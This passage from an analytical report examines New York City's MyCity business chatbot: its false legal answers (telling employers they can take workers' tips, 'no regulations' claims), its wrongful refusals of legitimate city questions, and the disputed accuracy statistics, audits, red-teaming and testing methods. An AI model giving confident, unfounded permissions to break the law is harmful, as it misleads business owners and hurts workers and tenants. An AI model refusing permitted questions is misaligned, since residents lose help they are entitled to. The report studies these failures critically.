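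Fraser mentioned one safeguard at the launch, saying that information going into the chatbot was "containerized", or kept separate, Government Technology reported. This protects data but does not make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

The choice of documents probably mattered more. In its reply to the audit by the New York City Comptroller, OTI described the original material as guidance on opening and running small businesses, local taxes, registration and licensing, along with training programs and other city resources. That description doesn't mention landlord and tenant law, or most labor law, much of which comes from the state. Reporters and lawyers asked the chatbot about both. The 2,000 pages could have covered permits thoroughly but included very little about evictions.

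### The answer on tips

The clearest example is the chatbot's reply to the question "Can I take a cut of my worker's tips?", which Boing Boing reproduced from The Markup's investigation. It began, "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips." It then cited the city's Payroll and Tip Reporting information for the rules that employers must report the tips employees declare to them, and that employees who get $20 or more a month in tips must declare all of them to their employer. It concluded, "Therefore, you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips."

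Wilkins pointed out in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* that the page was real and that the chatbot recited the reporting rules correctly. But according to Boing Boing, the page did not cover whether an employer could take tips.

The chatbot's conclusion that employers can keep some of their workers' tips also does not follow from the rules. Workers declare their tips so that the employer can withhold tax on them as the workers' income, which, if anything, suggests that the money belongs to the workers.

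Section 196-d of New York's Labor Law forbids employers from demanding or accepting any part of an employee's tips, directly or indirectly, or keeping any part of a charge they present to customers as a tip. Quartz noted that the state's Department of Labor reads the law the same way. Federal law has also barred employers from keeping tips since 2018.

Restaurants may legally count some tips toward the minimum wage and have waiters share tips with other service staff. These practices can look like exceptions to the ban on employers taking workers' tips. The first lowers the owner's wage bill, but in both cases the tips go to workers.

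The search most likely found a page about tips but not the ban on taking them. The ban is state law and may not have been in the city's business pages, or the reporting page may have scored higher in the search. The model then had to answer a yes-or-no question from text that supported neither answer. It began with "Yes", and the rest of the reply gave reasons for that answer because a language model generates each word to fit the words before it.

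Alternatively, the model may have received information about the ban and failed to use it. That seems less likely because the reply cited only the reporting page, but only the chatbot's internal records could confirm what happened.

The link gave owners a poor way to check the answer. The page had accurate information about tips and nothing that contradicted the chatbot, so owners who followed the link would have had to notice that it did not address their question. For those who did not click, the citation probably made the answer more convincing.

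### Missing rules and "no regulations"

The text that the model received probably lacked other rules besides the ban on taking tips. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, for example, asked about rents and lockouts, which fall under housing law, but the chatbot was a tool for small businesses. A language model with no relevant passage may still write a fluent answer, either from its training or by guessing. Training could also explain the outdated minimum wage, since text written before 2024 would have had the old figure, though an outdated city page would have produced the same mistake.

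The Markup reported answers on cash, schedule changes and rents that each said there were no regulations or restrictions at all. Such a claim covers the whole of the law, but a model that receives five passages out of thousands has a basis only for saying that those five do not mention a rule. The chatbot apparently stated that no rule existed when its sources merely did not mention one.

Business regulation consists largely of requirements and prohibitions, so when a passage is missing, the answer usually becomes too permissive. That may be why the recorded errors allowed something illegal far more often than they forbade something legal. But reporters were also looking for illegal advice, so the recorded errors may not be typical.

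Instructing the model to tell users when its passages do not cover a question should reduce wrong answers. But the model may not detect the gap, because a page full of rules about tips can easily seem to cover a question about tips even when it doesn't.

### Different answers to the same question

In 2025 the New York City Comptroller's auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from its property line. It replied that it had no information. When they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer.

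Chance is probably one cause. Developers usually let a language model choose each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, which makes its writing more natural. If a model gives "yes" a 70 percent chance of being the first word and "no" a 30 percent chance, about three in ten users would get an answer that starts with "no", and the rest of the answer would usually agree with it.

The auditors also noted that OTI kept updating the data behind the chatbot, which could change its answers from one week to the next. In the spring of 2024, The Markup repeated a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, and one of the new replies described the chatbot as "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer". The reporters had not seen that wording before and suspected that the city was changing the tool.

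OTI told the auditors that, despite its best efforts, generative AI might answer "the same exact question" inconsistently. That is true, but developers can reduce the randomness. The auditors replied that AI systems should be consistent under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A consistent chatbot could still have given the same wrong answer every time, as this one nearly did on housing vouchers.

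### Small changes of wording, and refusals

The auditors also typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful. When they changed the ending to "for 5 year old kid", the chatbot gave a detailed reply. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors were concerned that this would disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

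Both versions of the summer camp question contain the same words in a different order. A simple keyword search ignores word order, so it would have found the same passages for both. The difference therefore probably arose in a part of the system that is sensitive to order, such as the embedding model, a filter or the language model itself. Capital letters can also matter, because many models break "NYC" and "nyc" into different pieces of text.

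However, the auditors' evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The chatbot could give different answers to the same question, so one success and one failure may have been luck. To tell whether the wording made the difference, the auditors would have had to try each version many times, and they did not report doing so.

Many of the failures in 2025 were refusals. The chatbot declined to answer questions about trash collection schedules, business licenses and cash assistance, replying, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." All three are city government topics, so the reply was wrong and could have led residents to think the city did not handle them.

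One of OTI's weekly reports listed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered. It had not answered 23 of them, including how to apply for child care and who the mayor was. The 48 questions were not a random sample, so the chatbot's overall refusal rate may have been different.

A minimum score could explain the refusals and some of the sensitivity to wording. Developers often have a chatbot decline a question if no passage scores high enough. If the minimum were 0.80, the chatbot would answer a question whose best passage scored 0.81 but decline a rewording whose best passage scored 0.79. OTI never confirmed that the chatbot worked this way.

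A higher minimum prevents some answers based on irrelevant pages, but it also blocks more legitimate questions. The Markup observed that after its first reports, the city improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. The later refusals may have been partly a side effect of an attempt to stop the bad advice.

### The chatbot's answer about its own warning

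When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional advice, it answered yes despite the city's warning. A language model works only from its training and the text the system gives it with each question, which doesn't include a warning on the surrounding web page unless developers add it.

The chatbot therefore probably answered this question as it did any other, from passages about services for businesses, which would have made "yes" a natural reply. Adding the warning to the model's standing instructions would probably have fixed this error, but not the errors about tips or cash, where the missing information was a law.

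### What researchers have measured

Researchers have since measured similar failures in other systems that answer legal questions from documents. The most detailed results come from *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which compared eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The search methods were BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares lists of numbers as described above. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and two that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B.

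The systems answered 317 questions for which experts had approved the correct answers. Of these, 149 were about the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and 168 were about Luxembourg's civil code, in French. The researchers used data in which every answer had been split into separate factual claims and the claims compared with the evidence. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support even one claim.

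| Language model | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, E5 search | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, E5 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

Even if few of a chatbot's sentences are wrong, many people can still get a wrong answer. When GPT-4 used keyword search to answer questions about the GDPR, it made an average of 13.5 claims per answer, and only about 3 percent of them were hallucinated. But 46 of its 149 answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, and 32 of those 46 contained exactly one. The MyCity chatbot's reply about tips also combined accurate statements about reporting with a false one about who could keep the money.

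Neither search method was better overall. Compared with keyword search, E5 lowered GPT-4's error rate on both bodies of law but raised GPT-5's. Using a stronger model helped more often. Replacing Llama with GPT-4 cut the share of hallucinated answers by more than half on both bodies of law when the search used E5, but made almost no difference with keyword search on the GDPR.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, which call for some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims. By their definitions, it can never exceed the broader measure, yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the stricter figure is 16.6 percent and the broader one is 8.3 percent.

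They then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions from an outside legal expert. Some contained a false premise, such as asking how a law imposes a requirement it does not contain. A good answer has to reject the premise first. On the 26 such questions about the GDPR, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 11.5 to 53.9 percent, and all six systems did worse on these than on the other two types of question. The auditors' trash question took a similar form, a statement with a question mark at the end. An owner who already believes something is legal may well ask about it the same way.

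Some of the weaker systems also had trouble with the kind of questions ordinary citizens ask. On the civil code, Llama with keyword search hallucinated in 80 percent of its answers to citizens' questions, compared with 26 percent for legal experts' questions. GPT-5 with the same search did better on citizens' questions, hallucinating in 3 percent of its answers, compared with 12 percent for experts' questions. A public chatbot should therefore be tested with the public's questions, since one that answers lawyers well may not do the same for shopkeepers.

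Other research has also found that such errors are common, although the methods differ too much for direct comparison. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), by the same three researchers, cites earlier work that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialized legal AI tools. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, put the rate at very roughly 8 percent or more.

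The Canadian researchers also examined 25 statements that an automated judge had marked as unsupported, and found that it had marked about 40 percent of them too harshly. Automated scores can therefore exaggerate the problem, but some of the errors were real. One answer gave an applicant a responsibility that the source document explicitly assigned to the government, a mistake that finding the right document would not have prevented.

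Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem. They recommend work on keeping models faithful to their sources and on checking the premises of questions, but did not test either remedy. New York moved the chatbot to a stronger model, GPT-4o, in 2024. That may have prevented some errors, but the auditors still found inaccurate and inconsistent answers the following year.

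A more certain way to stop a chatbot from inventing law is not to have a model write the answers. The city's Department of Youth and Community Development already had such a chatbot. According to New York City's *LL35* (2026), the software works out what the user wants, ranks a set of predefined answers and returns the best match. It handles about 2,100 requests a day, compared with about 35 for the MyCity chatbot in the summer of 2025. Los Angeles also used carefully selected content without large language models, its chief information officer told Offenhartz.

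A chatbot like this can still select the wrong answer, and it can answer only questions that staff have anticipated. But a city employee would have had to write or approve any answer it gave employers about taking tips, and could have checked the law first.

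## How accurate the chatbot was

All the published figures for the chatbot's accuracy come from OTI's records. In its 19 December 2025 reply to the New York City Comptroller's audit, the agency wrote that the chatbot was consistently more than 95 percent accurate, had "nearly zero hallucinations" and drew negative feedback on about 2.25 percent of its responses. The auditors calculated an accuracy of 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025 and negative feedback of 71.4 percent. The two sides disagreed mostly about which totals to use as denominators for these percentages.

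OTI had been vaguer a year earlier. At a City Council hearing in September 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez told Fraser that people had received inaccurate answers to basic business questions as recently as the week before. Fraser replied that OTI had looked up every instance of someone asking the chatbot a question from the press reports. He said errors were rare apart from the reported cases, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). That is weak evidence of accuracy, because a question that few people ask produces few errors even if the chatbot always gets it wrong. Later in the hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), he said that OTI collected data on the accuracy of the answers, but he gave no percentage.

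### Two totals for the same questions

OTI calculated its accuracy rate from the "Count of User Prompts Recorded (Q&R)" in its weekly reports. The auditors used the larger "Number of User Prompts (Questions Asked)". Neither side explained why OTI had not recorded some of the questions, though "Q&R" probably stands for questions and responses.

Suppose users asked 250 questions in a week, about average that summer. If OTI recorded 230 of them and judged 221 answers accurate, its method would give 221/230, or 96 percent. The auditors' method would give 221/250, or 88 percent.

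By a rough estimate from the published rates, OTI's total left out between 2 and 14 percent of the questions. This assumes that both sides counted the same answers as accurate and that OTI's rate for August was between 95 and 99 percent.

Leaving out the missing questions would be reasonable if they were spam or offensive messages, which OTI monitored for, but not if they were legitimate questions that the chatbot had failed to answer.

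The chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 legitimate questions in the weekly report, which suggests that refusals were at least part of the problem. Five of the 23 were about child care, MyCity's most developed service. In a week of 250 questions, 23 failures would be 9 percent, too many for OTI's claim of more than 95 percent accuracy. Users would have had to ask more than 460 questions for 23 failures to fit that claim. So unless the week was unusually busy, OTI probably didn't count all of these refusals as errors.

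OTI also labeled some answers as having "Room for Improvement", and the auditors objected that its accuracy rate did not include them, presumably meaning that OTI had dropped them from the calculation. The auditors did not report how many answers had this label. For example, if OTI judged 200 answers accurate and 10 inaccurate, and gave 20 the label, dropping the 20 would give an accuracy of 95 percent (200/210). Counting them as inaccurate would give 87 percent (200/230). But an answer can be correct and still need better wording, and counting all 20 as accurate would give 96 percent (220/230). The auditors also don't appear to have added these answers back into their own calculation, so even their lower rates may be too high.

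### What OTI counted as a hallucination

OTI defined a hallucination as a false or made-up response. The definition included answers drawn from anything other than MyCity Business or 311 content, and answers "detached from factual or contextual reality" that mislead the user.

This definition is so broad that every false answer would count as a hallucination, which makes the claim of almost no hallucinations hard to accept. OTI put the chatbot's accuracy at 95 to 99 percent, so for the claim to hold, nearly all of the remaining 1 to 5 percent of answers would have to be faulty without being false, perhaps because they were incomplete or in the wrong language. That is possible, but all eight legal systems that Das and colleagues tested hallucinated in at least 8 percent of their answers, although the test questions were probably harder than most that New Yorkers asked.

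OTI's reviewers may also have missed some hallucinations. A reviewer who checked only whether an answer used city content could easily have passed the chatbot's answer about tips.

### What 70 ratings can show

Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to rate an answer. In July and August 2025 they asked a little over 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. Nineteen of the 70 respondents indicated that the answer was not helpful. Both published percentages follow from these numbers:

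- **The auditors:** 50 / 70 = 71.4 percent of ratings
- **OTI:** 50 / 2,200 = 2.3 percent of questions

The auditors pointed out that OTI's method counts everyone who did not click a button as satisfied. The same method applied to the 20 positive ratings would give a satisfaction rate of 0.9 percent.

The auditors' percentage accurately describes the people who left ratings, but those people may not be typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied ratings of Anthropic's Claude chatbot, warns that people may be more likely to rate answers that were notably good or bad.

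Neither figure measures how all users felt. If each rating belongs to a different question, 2,130 questions had no rating. The share of questions that left someone dissatisfied could then range from about 2 percent (50/2,200), if all the users who asked the unrated questions were satisfied, to about 99 percent (2,180/2,200), if none of them were. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the ratings alone cannot narrow the range.

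Few chatbot users leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chatbot for software developers rated only about 0.6 percent of exchanges. The figure for the MyCity chatbot was about 3 percent. *UXBench* (2026) found just 65 clicks on the dislike button in about 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rewording one, which it treated as signs of dissatisfaction. OTI could have looked for the same signs in its own records. They are imperfect, since people also repeat questions for other reasons, but they don't depend on anyone clicking a button.

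Even if every user had rated the chatbot's answers, the ratings would not have measured accuracy. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) describes experiments in which people cared whether an answer was correct, but adding errors to answers made no statistically significant difference to how correct people thought the answers were. A restaurant owner who wanted to stop taking cash might well have given the chatbot's wrong answer a thumbs-up.

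Ratings may also miss some of the worst errors that users do notice. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful answers, but when an answer seemed potentially harmful, some skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it.

### Faulty answers per month

To make the accuracy rates easier to judge, the table converts them into numbers of faulty answers a month. The figures are based on an assumed 1,100 questions a month, half the total for July and August 2025, with each rate applied to all of them. The table counts any answer that was not accurate as faulty and makes no adjustment for answers marked "Room for Improvement".

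| Accuracy rate | Faulty answers per month |
|---|---|
| 99 percent (OTI's highest) | 11 |
| 95 percent (OTI's lowest) | 55 |
| 92.7 percent (auditors' highest) | 80 |
| 84.8 percent (auditors' lowest) | 167 |

Over a year, the chatbot would have given 660 faulty answers at OTI's lowest rate and about 2,000 at the auditors' lowest. Many would have done little harm, because by then people were also asking about things like parking and garbage collection. But all of these rates count a wrong answer about evictions the same as one about parking.

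The totals were small mainly because few people used the chatbot. The youth department's chatbot received about 2,100 requests a day. At that volume, a system with 95 percent accuracy would give about 105 faulty answers a day. Fraser had hoped that a similar bot would eventually take 311 calls, so OTI needed a much lower error rate than one might assume from the chatbot's modest use.

### The auditors' own tests

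The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. They asked about government procedures, repeated questions that the press had reported it answering badly, entered inappropriate content and tried languages other than English.

They published few of the results. Their main examples were the questions about restaurant trash and summer camps. They did not report how many questions they asked or what share of the answers were right. They also did not report how the chatbot handled the questions from the press, so it is unclear whether in 2025 the chatbot was still telling employers that they could take workers' tips.

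The auditors acknowledged that their test results were "not projectable to their respective populations", which means the results cannot be used to estimate how often the chatbot failed overall. One pair of conflicting answers proves that the chatbot could be inconsistent, but not that it often was.

Based on their own tests, the auditors also argued that OTI's August 2025 report was unreliable because it listed no inconsistent responses. This criticism is only partly convincing. A reviewer reading users' conversations would notice an inconsistency only if two people had asked nearly the same question, which may rarely have happened with about 35 questions a day. The lack of reported inconsistencies may therefore not mean that the report was unreliable, but it is also poor evidence that the chatbot was consistent. Elsewhere, the auditors listed "inconsistent or inaccurate responses" among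 the problems in OTI's July and August reports, which does not entirely fit their claim that the August report listed no inconsistent ones.

### Response times

The audit also criticized the chatbot for being slow. OTI's policy for public websites requires pages to respond in under 3 seconds on average and in under 5 seconds at least 90 percent of the time. In OTI's own tests, the button that opened the chatbot took more than 24 seconds to load. For questions about 311 services, the 90th-percentile response time was between 12.4 and 16.2 seconds.

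OTI objected that the auditors had applied the wrong part of the policy. The policy allows pages that use forms or web services to take up to 30 seconds on average and up to 50 seconds 90 percent of the time. OTI classed the chatbot's responses as complex transactions of this kind. The auditors replied that opening the chatbot without asking it anything was a simple transaction.

The auditors' argument about the button is persuasive, since opening a chat window should not take 24 seconds. OTI has a better case on the answers, because the chatbot had to search the city's content and wait for a language model to write a reply. But the policy's 50-second limit is very generous for a chatbot, and the service could have met it and still felt slow.

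### The dispute over red-teaming

The auditors recommended that OTI red-team the chatbot, meaning deliberately try to make it fail to find its faults. OTI disagreed, saying it already did this, and pointed to its weekly reviews of the chatbot's responses for accuracy, relevance and bias. It also gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but it had too little detail for them to tell whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

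Weekly reviews are useful, but they can only find errors in answers to questions that users happen to ask, and months might pass before a landlord asked about locking out a tenant. A red team would ask about lockouts on purpose, in many different ways.

The 2023 test was also out of date by the time of the audit, because it covered neither the model nor much of the content that the chatbot was then using. The chatbot originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Fraser told the Council that OTI had replaced that model in the summer of 2024. OTI then added the 311 content in March 2025.

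Fraser had described the testing before the launch in citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). He said OTI had done a "substantial amount" of testing in-house and "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and gave their opinion of its look and feel. Those opinions could not show whether its answers about the law were correct. The Markup later found serious errors by asking ordinary questions about tips, cash and vouchers. The in-house testers probably had not asked such questions, or had not asked them enough times to see the wrong answers.

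OTI also complained that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context" and exaggerated how far the chatbot was from perfect. The auditors had the better argument, because although a few bad answers do not establish an error rate, the purpose of red-teaming is to find specific faults. OTI answered the recommendation by repeating that the chatbot was 95 to 99 percent accurate, but an average could not show that OTI had looked for such faults. A chatbot could be right 97 percent of the time overall and still give landlords the wrong answer about lockouts every time.

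### What a sound test would need

OTI had no settled standard to follow, although the basic method for measuring an error rate is much older than AI. In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held workshops on monitoring AI systems already in use, where participants complained that they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in detail. According to Smart Cities Dive, the State Comptroller found in a follow-up to a 2023 audit that OTI had yet to finish its own procedures for monitoring the accuracy of AI tools.

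OTI should have started with a random sample of the questions people really asked, including those missing from its recorded total. For an accuracy rate p measured on n randomly chosen questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 questions and 90 percent accuracy, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish OTI's 95 percent from the auditors' lowest figure of 84.8 percent. The sample would cover more than a third of a month's questions, which is a lot of work for reviewers but not unreasonable for a public legal information service.

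A random sample is less useful for finding rare errors. If 400 answers include no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75 percent. With 1,100 questions a month, that would be about eight dangerous answers. OTI would therefore have needed a separate set of questions about high-risk subjects such as evictions, wages and discrimination. It should have reported those results separately, because mixing them into the random sample would distort the overall rate.

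Lawyers should check the answers to legal questions. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues asked four lawyers to each review ten chatbot conversations in their own fields. The lawyers found that chatbots often gave advice without first asking for essential facts, a fault that checking citations would not reveal. The same problem could arise with questions about housing vouchers, because the exceptions depend on facts about the owner and the building. A reviewer without legal training might accept a yes or no that ignores these facts.

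The scoring should also reflect how much harm an error could do. Two chatbots could each get 5 answers in 100 wrong, but one might give the wrong opening hours five times, while the other does so four times and also tells a landlord that a lockout is legal. If a wrong opening time counts as 1 and the lockout answer as 100, the two chatbots' harm scores are 5 and 104. People would disagree about the weights, so testers should choose them before seeing the answers and publish the unweighted counts as well.

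Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, offer another way to keep trivial questions from inflating a score. They built a test of 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in the United States, Canada and Australia, leaving out trivia and common knowledge. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. The best of the ten AI systems tested scored 78 percent, and on average the systems did worse on local government than on federal. These scores are not comparable with OTI's 95 percent, because accuracy rates depend heavily on which questions testers ask and what they accept as correct, and this test was harder and more strictly scored.

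Refusals should be counted separately. The chatbot responded to 25 of the 48 questions on OTI's list. Even if all 25 answers were correct, making it 100 percent accurate on the questions it answered, it would have helped with only 52 percent of the list. Some refusals are correct, however. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) tested public-service chatbots on a separate set of questions that they should refuse. OTI could likewise have reported how often the chatbot refused legitimate questions and how often it answered ones it should have refused.

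Finally, testers should ask each question several times. Escher and colleagues ran each test conversation three times per model. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. If a chatbot always gets the same 10 percent of questions wrong, its developers can look for missing or misleading pages on those subjects, but if it gets every question wrong 10 percent of the time, better pages may not help.

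Asking the same question several times also makes an occasional error much easier to catch. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 30 percent of the time, a tester who asks once has a 70 percent chance of missing the problem, compared with about 3 percent for a tester who asks ten times. OTI would have needed to repeat these tests after each major change, including the new model in 2024 and the addition of 311 content in 2025.

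## From the first reports of errors to the shutdown

On 2 April 2024, four days after The Markup published its tests, Adams told reporters that the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it. It stayed online for another 22 months, during which the city changed its warnings, its language model and the subjects it covered. The city shut it down only after Mamdani had taken office and looked for savings.

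### Adams's reasons for keeping it

Adams acknowledged the errors. "It's wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it," he said, according to *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024). He called the chatbot a pilot and argued that new technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks". Offenhartz also reported him saying that people who know technology know this is how it is done, and that only fearful people would run away from a tool because it was not yet working as they wanted. He promised that New York would eventually have "the best chatbot system on the globe".

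His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early website for driving directions. She said "bad things were happening" in MapQuest's first years but that it was now almost perfect, The Markup reported. Malhotra, whose company had worked on the chatbot, had made a similar point at the panel in March, before the errors became public. He said that being first with a new technology carried some risk and that people should "expect some bumps".

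Kim also told the panel that the chatbot was a "baby step" into AI and that people could get help from it at any hour "without being put on hold". The city's 311 line already took calls around the clock, so the main benefit was a shorter wait.

In September 2024 Fraser told the City Council that the chatbot was a first test of whether software could handle simple requests for information that would otherwise go to 311. The test was limited to small business services and "seemed to work out very well", he said, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024). He planned to open the chatbot to everything 311 handled, to shorten waits and let agents concentrate on people who needed urgent help. That plan probably explains OTI's persistence with the chatbot better than its modest use does, because closing it would also have set back the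 expansion.

Adams was right that real use reveals faults that office testing misses. OTI's testers had apparently not found the wrong answers on tips or cash. But about six months of public use had not brought these faults to the city's attention either, or at least had not led the city to fix them. "We took the whole story and we gave it over to the team," Adams said of The Markup's article. The developers were working from a list of errors that journalists had compiled.

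Wrong answers from the chatbot can be harder to notice than wrong directions from MapQuest. A driver finds out during the trip, but a restaurant owner who wrongly refuses cash may find out only when fined, and a landlord who turns away a voucher holder may never find out. The tenants and workers who lose the most from such answers were not using the chatbot, so they had no answer to report.

The city received little feedback of this kind. The City of New York's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists only 16 questions and complaints received by the small business department about the whole MyCity business site in 2024, a year when national news outlets were reporting the chatbot's mistakes. That was far too few for a plan that relied on the public to find the faults, though OTI could have read the low number as a sign of satisfaction.

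Fraser told the Council that OTI had also received a lot of positive feedback. As an example, he cited business owners who said on the day of the launch that starting up would have been much easier if the chatbot had existed at the time, according to citymeetings.nyc. Those owners were imagining how they would have used it, so their praise is fair evidence that people wanted such a tool, but not that its answers were right.

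Adams's argument also does not fully support his conclusion. The city could have tested the chatbot in real use with a few hundred volunteers who knew they were testing it, while staff checked the answers. Instead, the city displayed the chatbot prominently on its business homepage, even during the week of the bad press, as Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024) pointed out.

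Adams's administration did end some of its experiments. In 2023 Adams put a 400-pound security robot in the Times Square subway station to help the police deter crime, and the city retired it about five months later. Allen recalled that commuters had noticed it never seemed to do anything and could not use the stairs. The robot was easier for passersby to judge than the chatbot, which took some knowledge of the law to evaluate.

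### What the critics wanted

The critics agreed that the chatbot was giving dangerous answers but disagreed about what the city should do. Andrew Rigie, who spoke for restaurants and bars, commended the city for trying to help small businesses with AI. But he warned that a tool giving wrong legal information could be "a massive liability" and asked for it to be "fixed asap", The Markup reported.

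Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC went further, saying that the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately. She and Rigie may have differed partly because of whom they represented. Her organization represents tenants, who could have lost their homes if landlords acted on the chatbot's answers about lockouts, while Rigie's members were the intended users and would have benefited from a chatbot that worked.

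Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, told Offenhartz that city officials were rolling out unproven software "without oversight", and called Adams's idea of letting users find the problems "reckless and irresponsible". State Senator Kristen Gonzalez called the chatbot's release "a major error" at the Council's hearing that September, according to Vikram (2024), in *MyCity Chatbot, School Bus Transportation Services*.

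Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a center on responsible technology at Brown University, wrote to Offenhartz that cities should think about what problem they want a chatbot to solve. If it replaces a person, he argued, the city loses accountability and gets nothing in return. The last claim is too strong, since callers who no longer wait on hold do get something. But the objection has some force, because Fraser told the Council that most people were satisfied with 311's human agents. The city was therefore proposing to move callers from a service they liked to one with known faults.

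The disagreement was more about who should bear the risk while the city fixed the chatbot than about the facts. Adams considered the harm of giving up a useful technology but said little about the harm to people affected by wrong answers. He also presented the alternative as abandoning the chatbot permanently. The city could have suspended it for a few weeks, corrected what it could and brought it back. This would have inconvenienced business owners very little, since they had managed without it until the previous autumn.

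### What the city changed

The city rewrote the warning within days of the first article, without announcing it. The city now described the chatbot more prominently as "a beta product" whose answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". It advised users to double-check answers through the links or on the MyCity Business site, not to treat them as legal or professional advice, and not to enter sensitive information. According to the real estate site Brick Underground, the city also added that the chatbot had limited knowledge of anything outside business topics. The new warning gave clearer instructions than the old one but seems to have dropped the admission that content might be "harmful or biased".

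Correcting the answers took longer. OTI said that week that it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as early as the following week. When Entrepreneur tested the chatbot on 5 April, it already answered some of the questions from The Markup's article correctly. But the reporters also asked a new question, whether a business had to post an item's full price, including any credit card surcharge. The chatbot said no, although a law in force since February required it. One test isn't conclusive, but this is what one would expect if the team had started with the questions in the article. Correcting those answers would improve the results of later press tests but do little for business owners who asked about something else.

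The table shows the broader changes that followed. It combines the City of New York's list for 2024 with later changes that New York City Comptroller auditors and The Markup described.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early April 2024 | Stronger warnings on the page |
| April 2024 | Several rounds of "prompt tuning", or rewriting the model's standing instructions, and new settings |
| May 2024 | A new language model, GPT-4 Turbo |
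| June 2024 | Another new model, GPT-4o |
| August 2024 | Sorting of users' questions into categories, and more figures on OTI's internal dashboard |
| September 2024 | Fixes to match changes in the site's translation service |
| March 2025 | Content from 311 added |
| By January 2026 | Users had to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking anything |

The city's list describes the new instructions and both new models as having "improved response quality", but gives no measurements. A newer model probably helped, but it is harder to say how much, because two of the three changes came within about a month of each other, and OTI improved its own figures on the questions only after all three. By August the chatbot had been open to the public for eleven months.

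The chatbot also began to refuse more questions. According to citymeetings.nyc, Fraser told the Council that OTI had added controls after the change of model, so that the chatbot would display a notice when a question was outside its scope and refer users to the disclaimer. This was a reasonable precaution for a business tool that people were asking about evictions. It became awkward when OTI widened the scope to city services in general, because the chatbot kept refusing questions it was now meant to answer.

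OTI's decision to expand the chatbot is the hardest part of the record to defend. At a September 2024 Council hearing where Gutiérrez raised the chatbot's continuing errors, Fraser said details of an expansion would come within a month. The expansion came in March 2025. OTI may have been relying on its weekly accuracy figures, which it considered excellent, but it had published no test showing that the chatbot now gave the right answers on tips, cash or vouchers. The plan to relieve 311 gave OTI a reason to expand the chatbot, but Adams had promised to find the problems and fix them.

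By the end of 2025, OTI still had no plans to end the chatbot's beta test. It wrote in its reply to the audit that the chatbot would stay in beta while the agency "continues to assess this Artificial Intelligence tool". A beta test normally leads to a finished product or a withdrawal. Adams had asked for patience on the grounds that the chatbot was at an early stage, which was fair only if that stage was meant to end.

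### Could a warning make it safe?

The city relied heavily on its disclaimers. When auditors raised the chatbot's errors in 2025, OTI listed the notice about beta testing alongside the problems it had fixed. It is unclear whether any warning could have worked on a tool meant to give people official information they could trust.

A warning to double-check the chatbot's answers can work if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose an owner asks which permit a sidewalk café needs, and the chatbot names one and links to the page for it. The owner can open the page and confirm the name in a minute. Finding that page without the chatbot might have taken twenty, so the chatbot is still useful even when the owner checks its answer.

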